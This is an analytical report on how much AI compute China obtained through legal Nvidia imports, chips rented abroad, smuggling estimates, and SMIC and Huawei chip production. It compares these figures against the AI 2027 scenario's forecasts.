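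About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Chinese officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all. The officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for running models.

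Prices suggest that the companies themselves wanted far more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China at all, cost more than 20 million yuan.

### How many H200s Nvidia delivered

Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. They brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). In the same results, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the following quarter.

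That assumption was too low. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. That was only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. She also said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

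Nvidia has not said how many H200s it sold for the $2.4 billion. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, it would be between 69,000 and 96,000. The previous quarter's sales would add at most 36,000, for a total of roughly 70,000 to 130,000 H200s, equivalent to the same number of H100e.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost at least $15 billion at those prices, several times what Nvidia has earned from licensed sales, so most of them are probably unsold stock that belongs to Nvidia or its partners. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers.

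Some of the chips Nvidia has sold may be in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. Several large internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, and small quantities have arrived through intermediaries. A reasonable guess is that legal H200s had added between 30,000 and 100,000 H100e to the mainland's compute by late November.

The earlier period matters more for comparison with AI 2027, which forecast that legal imports would add 250,000 H100e in the year to mid-2026. At the same assumed prices, Nvidia's H200 sales by late July came to at most 36,000 H100e, and its H20 sales after the reversal were very small. China would have needed to buy a great many AMD chips to make up the difference.

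The figure could rise quickly. If Beijing admitted the whole Hong Kong stockpile, China would gain 600,000 H100e, more than all its earlier legal purchases. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the card stays below a TPP of 4,800, each provides at most 0.3 H100e, and the whole order at most 900,000. The card probably has slower memory than the H20, since the April 2025 requirement covers any chip that matches the H20's bandwidth. Nvidia may deliver fewer cards than were ordered, and Beijing may not let them all in.

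### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can rent the Blackwell chips they can't buy. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At Dean's rating of 2.5 H100e each, the contract provides 37,500 H100e, the same as 250,000 H20s. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers there often reserve compute for five to seven years, so these deals are more like long leases than the hourly rentals cloud companies are known for.

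Much of this capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Oracle runs a cluster there for ByteDance, and ChinaTalk considers this cluster the most important uncertainty in its estimate of rented compute. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a data centre in Johor with about 584,000 H100e, more than all the chips China has bought legally. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips, and the site is not evidence of Chinese use.

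The arrangement was generally legal because US export law regulates the movement of items. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A chip that was shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and stayed there therefore did not count as an export to China, even if all its users were in Beijing.

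Buying the same chip in Malaysia, however, required a licence under the rule on foreign subsidiaries. Many companies seem to have been unsure whether that rule still applied after May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the subsidiary rule still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that, before then, Chinese companies might have acquired Blackwell chips without the required licences through units in countries such as Malaysia. Any chips obtained this way would count as illegal purchases, although the buyers may look much like renters to outsiders.

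The rules on renting and buying were also inconsistent. As the H200 rule took effect in January 2026, members of Congress were trying to restrict cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's policy memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticized the "mixed signals" about US goals. For most of 2026, a Chinese company needed both a US licence and Chinese approval to buy an H200, but needed no US licence to rent a B200, which is more than twice as fast.

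The distance between China and a rented data centre does not seem to prevent large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for them, because data takes too long to travel between the two. But the chips that constantly exchange data during training are all in or near the same building, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and receive results. A reader made the same objection and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were the more serious obstacle. The training runs by Alibaba and ByteDance are also evidence against ChinaTalk's view.

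### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and they apparently don't tell the US government either. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, therefore sets an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts from Epoch AI's count of US-designed chips and removes those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

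| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Subtract sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Subtract compute set aside for leading US AI developers | 11 million |
| Subtract part of the chips held by smaller, unidentified buyers | 9 million |

King's figure of 9 million H100e is all the compute that cloud companies could rent to anyone. China could be using that much only if every other customer in the world were using none. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the compute China rents, and it is almost no help in estimating the likely amount.

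The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. A somewhat higher number seems more likely, since the reports don't cover every contract, although some of the reported capacity may not have been running yet.

ChinaTalk tried to allow for the missing contracts. It assigned a range to each known project, added a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and ran a simulation that drew values from these ranges many thousands of times. The middle result was 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This agrees fairly well with King's lower bound, but both estimates depend on public reports of the same large projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

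King calculates that even a modest amount of rented compute would increase China's total by over 60%. The percentage depends on how much compute China has at home. If that is ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e, another 670,000 would add 37% and 1.03 million would add 57%.

Either amount is between 3 and 5% of the 20 million H100e. Dean allowed 4.5% of world compute at the end of 2024 for rented and smuggled chips together, so that allowance was about the right size for renting alone.

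### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS changed the law with a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Renting out compute is still not an export in itself, but now anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China.

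Compute is significant above a total TPP of 12 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), an analysis of an earlier rule, equates a TPP of 790 million with about 50,000 H100s. By the same conversion:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This is a low limit. Tencent's contract in Japan is about 50 times as large, and 760 H100s is well under half the number of chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count together towards it. The limit also applies if an operator bought the chips for other customers and later switches them to Chinese customers.

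Morrison Foerster describes two further measures. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies must also obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This penalty gives BIS power over operators that want to buy more Nvidia chips, which is most of them, but less power over any that already have all the chips they need.

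The rule's effect will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants and how it applies an exception for commercial recommender systems, presumably the software that selects videos and posts for users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would have an obvious interest in that exception. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's lawyers also think some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to challenge.

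For now, the rule has probably removed little of the compute that Chinese companies were renting, but its effect on their plans is clearer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually has a major release about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If compute alone set the pace, a doubling of the interval would suggest that Moonshot gets about half of its compute from abroad.

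Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. One of the sources said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The loss of rented chips would therefore explain only part of the delay.

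Data-centre operators in Asia have begun to look for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Prices would be expected to drop if Chinese demand were falling, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

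## Smuggled chips

Chinese companies also get Nvidia chips from smugglers, who send them to China without the licence US law requires. AI 2027 lists smuggling first among China's sources of compute. No one has records of the whole trade, so researchers infer its size from criminal cases, journalists' conversations with sellers and mismatches in customs data. The main estimates of the amount smuggled up to the end of 2025 are about 450,000 and 660,000 H100e, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 200,000 or well over a million.

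Early forecasts were far lower. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected only hundreds of restricted chips to reach China in 2023. They thought smugglers could bring in about 5,500 in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures. Their 95% range for 2025 was 150 to 200,000 chips, entirely below Epoch AI's later central estimate of 280,000 for that year. They were more accurate about how the chips would be smuggled. They expected a few cloud companies buying in bulk to move about nine times as many chips as a large number of shell companies placing small orders, and the largest cases alleged since then involve bulk purchases.

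Their report came out in October 2023, the month BIS banned sales of the A800 and H800. That ban and the H20 ban of April 2025 gave Chinese buyers more reason to buy from smugglers.

### Counting chips that leave the legal supply

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026. It estimates the trade twice, once from chips diverted from the legal supply outside China and once from chips bought inside China. The two results should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and bought. Both cover finished chips and servers that physically entered China by the end of 2025. They leave out rented chips and the foreign memory and logic dies that go into Chinese-branded chips.

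Epoch AI collected the chip-smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors and journalists have alleged. They add up to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nine-tenths of the compute. The other ten cases range from a student with six chips to a company with about 10,000.

Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts the total. For Supermicro it counts between half and all of the alleged amount, and for Megaspeed between none and all. It also takes off about a fifth for errors in the allegations generally. With the midpoint of each range, a simplified version of the calculation is:

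(141,000 × 0.75) + (111,000 × 0.5) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

This is the smuggling that has come to light. To get the total, Epoch AI divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have discovered. The result depends heavily on that rate:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
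| 50% | 306,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the simplified version gives nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate.

There is little direct evidence of what share of chip smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI's central estimate of 25% draws on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects investigators to detect more chip smuggling than some other kinds of illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The study's main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, while an endnote gives 10 to 60%.

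A single detection rate for all cases may also be wrong. A scheme worth billions of dollars is presumably easier to notice than a suitcase of chips. If investigators have already found most of the large schemes, dividing the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures by 25% adds hundreds of thousands of H100e that don't exist. But investigations take years, and some large schemes from 2025 may still be undiscovered.

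### Counting chips on sale in China

Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so many sellers advertise and journalists can find them. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

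Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, a method it took from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges, on a scale of ratios, is about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

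Some companies import chips for themselves without using a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors:

120,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

The volume per vendor is the weakest part of the estimate, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. A few very large sellers could account for much of the market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025, during the H20 ban, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI raised its upper limit for those months to 40,000 chips a year per vendor. It also widened its range for the number of vendors in 2025, because fewer journalists had counted them.

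For both years together, this method gives about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two results

Epoch AI's final estimate, a weighted average of the two, is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. xAI, a leading American AI company, had about 660,000 H100e of compute at the time.

The average gives more weight to the diversion estimate, because the cases behind that estimate come with specific quantities. The result is still closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 because Epoch AI averages the individual simulation results instead of the two medians. Both simulations produce a few extremely high totals, which pull the average up.

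Averaging the two simulations also narrows the range, since an extreme result from one is usually averaged with an ordinary result from the other. That is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors, but they share several cases and rely partly on the same journalists, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the total is above 300,000, which seems too confident when its own diversion estimate allows for 180,000.

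### Why other estimates are lower

CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk used that estimate as a starting point for 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these median figures:

| Period and source | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |
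| Both years, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 | 1.20 |
| Both years, Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 | 1.42 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's estimate is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because it assumes the smuggled chips were faster. For 2024 it assumes about 83% were H100s or H200s, against about 67% for CNAS, with the rest mostly A100s, which each count as a third of an H100. For 2025 it assumes about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The evidence supports Epoch AI here. The Financial Times found that the Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available smuggled chip, and both of the largest alleged cases involve many Blackwells.

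ChinaTalk's total also counts each of about 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, although under CNAS's mix of chips they would be worth only about 103,000 H100e. Correcting this would make the total about 415,000 H100e.

All three estimates use the CNAS method or its results, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

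### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that an unnamed company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. It alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

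Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to 141,000 H100e. At the same ratio, the $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e. The $510 million is the only specific amount that prosecutors say reached China, though they also allege that most of the company's servers went there.

One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

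Taiwan indicted nine more people in August for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

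### The Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 chips is the difference. Some or all of them may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check, which is why Epoch AI allows that none may have gone to China.

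No criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported by 24 November 2026. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but they are still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

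On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which bars exporters from supplying them without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. The decision followed pressure from Congress and a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive.

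The listing probably had little immediate effect on supply, since Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS had worded the listing broadly enough to cover chips made outside the United States. BIS says the wording does cover them, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

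### Malaysian and Chinese customs records

Government trade statistics can be used to check for smuggling without relying on indictments or interviews. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026 and considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

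The $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, or about 140,000 at the higher resale prices that the Financial Times reported. Either figure makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more believable. But the gap should not be added to the alleged cases, because some servers may be in both.

The gap in Malaysia's export figures could also have innocent causes. Countries often classify goods differently and may differ in how they treat goods that only pass through a port. Some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. Still, a lot of hardware is missing from the figures, and smuggling is a plausible explanation for much of it.

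Records that name specific chips show far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It believes these figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

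### Smuggling in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate ends with 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is mostly about enforcement. In June Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common design, that would be fewer than 600 chips. In November Singapore charged a fifth person in a fraud case over server purchases, and that charge involves 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). U.S. prosecutors charged a California man around the start of October with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reports. At the Supermicro ratio, those servers would provide about 17,000 H100e.

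Prosecutors usually bring charges long after the shipments, so more cases in 2026 don't mean that more chips entered China that year. The cases may instead be a sign that fewer did. Epoch AI suggested in April that disrupting several large operations could reduce the flow. Later US measures could reduce it further: the November rule requiring licences for chip exports to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and the export-control bills that Congress may attach to its annual defence legislation.

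The incentive to smuggle remained strong because Beijing kept most of the legal H200s out of mainland China. Banned Blackwell servers were still on sale there in late October, but at very high prices, which suggests that smugglers were supplying some chips but not enough to meet demand.

### How well the scenario's picture fits

AI 2027 predicted that smugglers would bring 60,000 GB300s into China in the year to mid-2026, which it counted as 450,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for calendar year 2025 is close, at 480,000 H100e, but its 90% range runs from 189,000 to 1.3 million, and the two periods overlap by only six months. The prediction was therefore a good guess at the scale of smuggling in 2025, but there is no comparable estimate for the first half of 2026.

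The scenario was also right that smugglers would carry recent chips. Nvidia began shipping Blackwells in quantity only around the start of 2025, and by April smugglers were allegedly already taking them to China. But the smuggled chips seem to have been a mix of Blackwells and older models rather than the very latest systems, so supplying the same compute took far more chips.

In the scenario, smuggling provides 30% of the compute that China adds in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025, and its 90% range implies a share of between a fifth and more than half. It is therefore fair to say that China relied heavily on smuggling in 2025, but smuggled chips probably didn't provide most of its compute.

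It is less clear whether smuggling can keep pace with world chip production. On Epoch AI's figures, smuggled compute roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, mostly because the chips were faster. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. Dean expected world production to grow from 11 million H100e in 2025 to 25 million in 2026. To supply the same share as in 2025, smugglers would have to bring in about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, while governments were prosecuting some of the largest alleged suppliers.

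Counting smuggled chips may also overstate how useful they would be to the single national site in AI 2027. Many entered China in batches of a few hundred for different buyers. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not repair large clusters of them if they broke down, and that it is unclear how easily other engineers could.

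## Logic dies from SMIC and TSMC

AI 2027 expected Huawei to supply more than half of the compute that China added in the year to mid-2026. Huawei designs its Ascend chips but depends on other companies to make the logic dies. Until 2025, many of the dies came from a stock that TSMC had made. Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer. SMIC can probably make enough dies for all the chips Huawei can finish, but its manufacturing process is about five years behind TSMC's, and the gap is growing.

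### Printing fine lines with older machines

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine called a scanner shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML's EUV scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC has only deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. The best of these, called immersion scanners, use 193 nanometres and sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

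A single exposure in an immersion scanner can print lines about 80 nanometres apart. In N+3, SMIC's newest process, the finest wires are only 32.5 nanometres apart, as Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found when they took apart a Huawei phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis. SMIC makes up the difference by multiplying the lines after it prints them. Their measurements suggest that it forms the fins, the thin silicon ridges that carry current through each transistor, in four steps:

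1. SMIC prints template lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. It coats the sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line itself. Two walls remain where there was one line, so the spacing falls to 64 nanometres.
3. It repeats the process with the walls as templates, which brings the spacing down to 32 nanometres.
4. It etches the resulting pattern into the silicon.

Each extra round of patterning takes more machine time, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers. The patterns also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and each step is another chance for a defect. According to the policy journal American Affairs, SMIC has pushed ASML's machines beyond their intended use to make Huawei's most advanced chips, and yields have often been poor and erratic.

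Ahmad and Wagner calculate that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV. N6 reaches its density with wires about 40 nanometres apart, which need only one round of doubling. SMIC has matched that density, but at a higher cost and with less control over the process.

### What the equipment controls cover

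SMIC needs these extra steps because ASML cannot sell its EUV machines to China. The United States restricted exports of other advanced chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Japan announced its own controls in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June (Grunewald and Phenicie, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, 2023). These controls also cover some immersion scanners.

The export controls leave large gaps. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis study, that ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 scanner, which can make 7 nm-class chips, to China and even to some SMIC factories. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment.

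ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the US has made no substantive change to its equipment controls since December 2024. American companies are not allowed to service their machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still service theirs. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years in the lithography business, estimates that about 350 immersion scanners are operating in China.

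The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would close many of these gaps. It would ban sales of immersion scanners to all of China and restrict every factory run by SMIC, Huawei or Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a statement from its House sponsor's office. If allies did not match the American rules, including those on servicing, within 150 days, the US would impose them directly on foreign companies. By late November the bill was part of the Senate's annual defence legislation.

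The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's chief financial officer said the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

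If ASML stopped servicing SMIC's scanners, the losses would be hard to predict. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would all stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop, because most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and could keep maintaining them for a new employer. Spare parts would be a bigger problem, and China has no replacement ready for a scanner that fails permanently.

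### Why Huawei shrank its dies

If defects fall at random on a wafer and any defect ruins a die, the yield is:

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

Huawei used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C and two of about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950. SMIC does not publish its defect density. For illustration, suppose it is 0.26 per square centimetre, the density at which 70% of phone-sized dies of 137 square millimetres work. Then:

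665 mm²: exp(−0.26 × 6.65) ≈ 18%

400 mm²: exp(−0.26 × 4.00) ≈ 35%

More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so the number of chips rises faster than the yield:

| For one 300 mm wafer | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit | 80 | 143 |
| Dies that work | 14 | 51 |
| Chips, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |

The smaller design gives Huawei about three and a half times as many chips from the same wafer. Each chip has 40% less silicon for arithmetic, but the total area of working silicon doubles. A company with a mature process would gain much less, because at 0.1 defects per square centimetre the larger design would yield 51% and the smaller 67%.

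Real yields depend on more than this formula. Designers can build in spare circuits so that a die survives some defects, but N+3 is new and may have more defects than the example assumes. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change, because the 950 depends much more heavily on SMIC than the 910C did.

Die size also helps explain why two TechInsights assessments seem to conflict. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 good enough for phones but not viable for data-centre AI chips, because yields on such large dies would be low. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) said that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei uses this approach in the 950, although packaging can fail too.

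### How many wafers China can process

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to start 45,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm-class and more advanced processes by the end of the year. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative.

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (February 2026), citing Nikkei, put the whole country's output of such chips much lower, at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month. China aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some of Nikkei's sources mentioned a goal of another 500,000 by 2030.

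| Figure | Factories | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, end of 2025 | SMIC | 45,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | SMIC | 60,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2027 | SMIC | 80,000 |
| TrendForce, February 2026 | All of China | under 20,000 |
| TrendForce, target for 2027 or 2028 | All of China | 100,000 |

The first figure is for capacity and Nikkei's is for output, which may explain part of the difference. A factory that is still installing machines or tuning a new process produces less than its nominal capacity. Even so, SMIC's real output in early 2026 could have been less than half of what Patel and colleagues projected.

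Hua Hong, another Chinese manufacturer, can now reportedly make 7 nm-class chips and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. The licensing makes controls aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

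Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cite reports that Huawei's factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, but that timeline now looks too early. Among the Huawei-linked companies, in February 2026 PengXinWei was mainly a site for research and pilot production, and Guangmao was still preparing to make advanced chips.

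### How many wafers Huawei needs

Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC to get millions of Ascend dies. They write that this would be millions "per month", but 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million of the large 910C dies even if every one works, so they must mean per year. At the illustrative defect density, a year's supply of 240,000 wafers would give:

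240,000 × 14 ≈ 3.4 million 910C dies, or 1.7 million chips

240,000 × 51 ≈ 12 million Ascend 950 dies, or 6 million chips

Huawei will make far fewer than 6 million. Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If a fifth of them fail in packaging, Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies, or about 4,400 wafers a month. With twice the defect density, it would need about 12,500 wafers a month, still below even the figure Nikkei reported.

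Huawei also needs these wafers for phones, and SMIC has other customers for them. Making 40 million phone chips a year takes about 10,000 wafers a month if 70% of the dies work. Patel and colleagues note that SMIC has given only a small part of its capacity to Ascend dies because small phone chips make better business sense. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 and depends on SMIC's N+2 process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

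SMIC's capacity appears tight. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, though the utilization figure includes its many older production lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of 7 nm-class capacity as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than China's ability to design chips.

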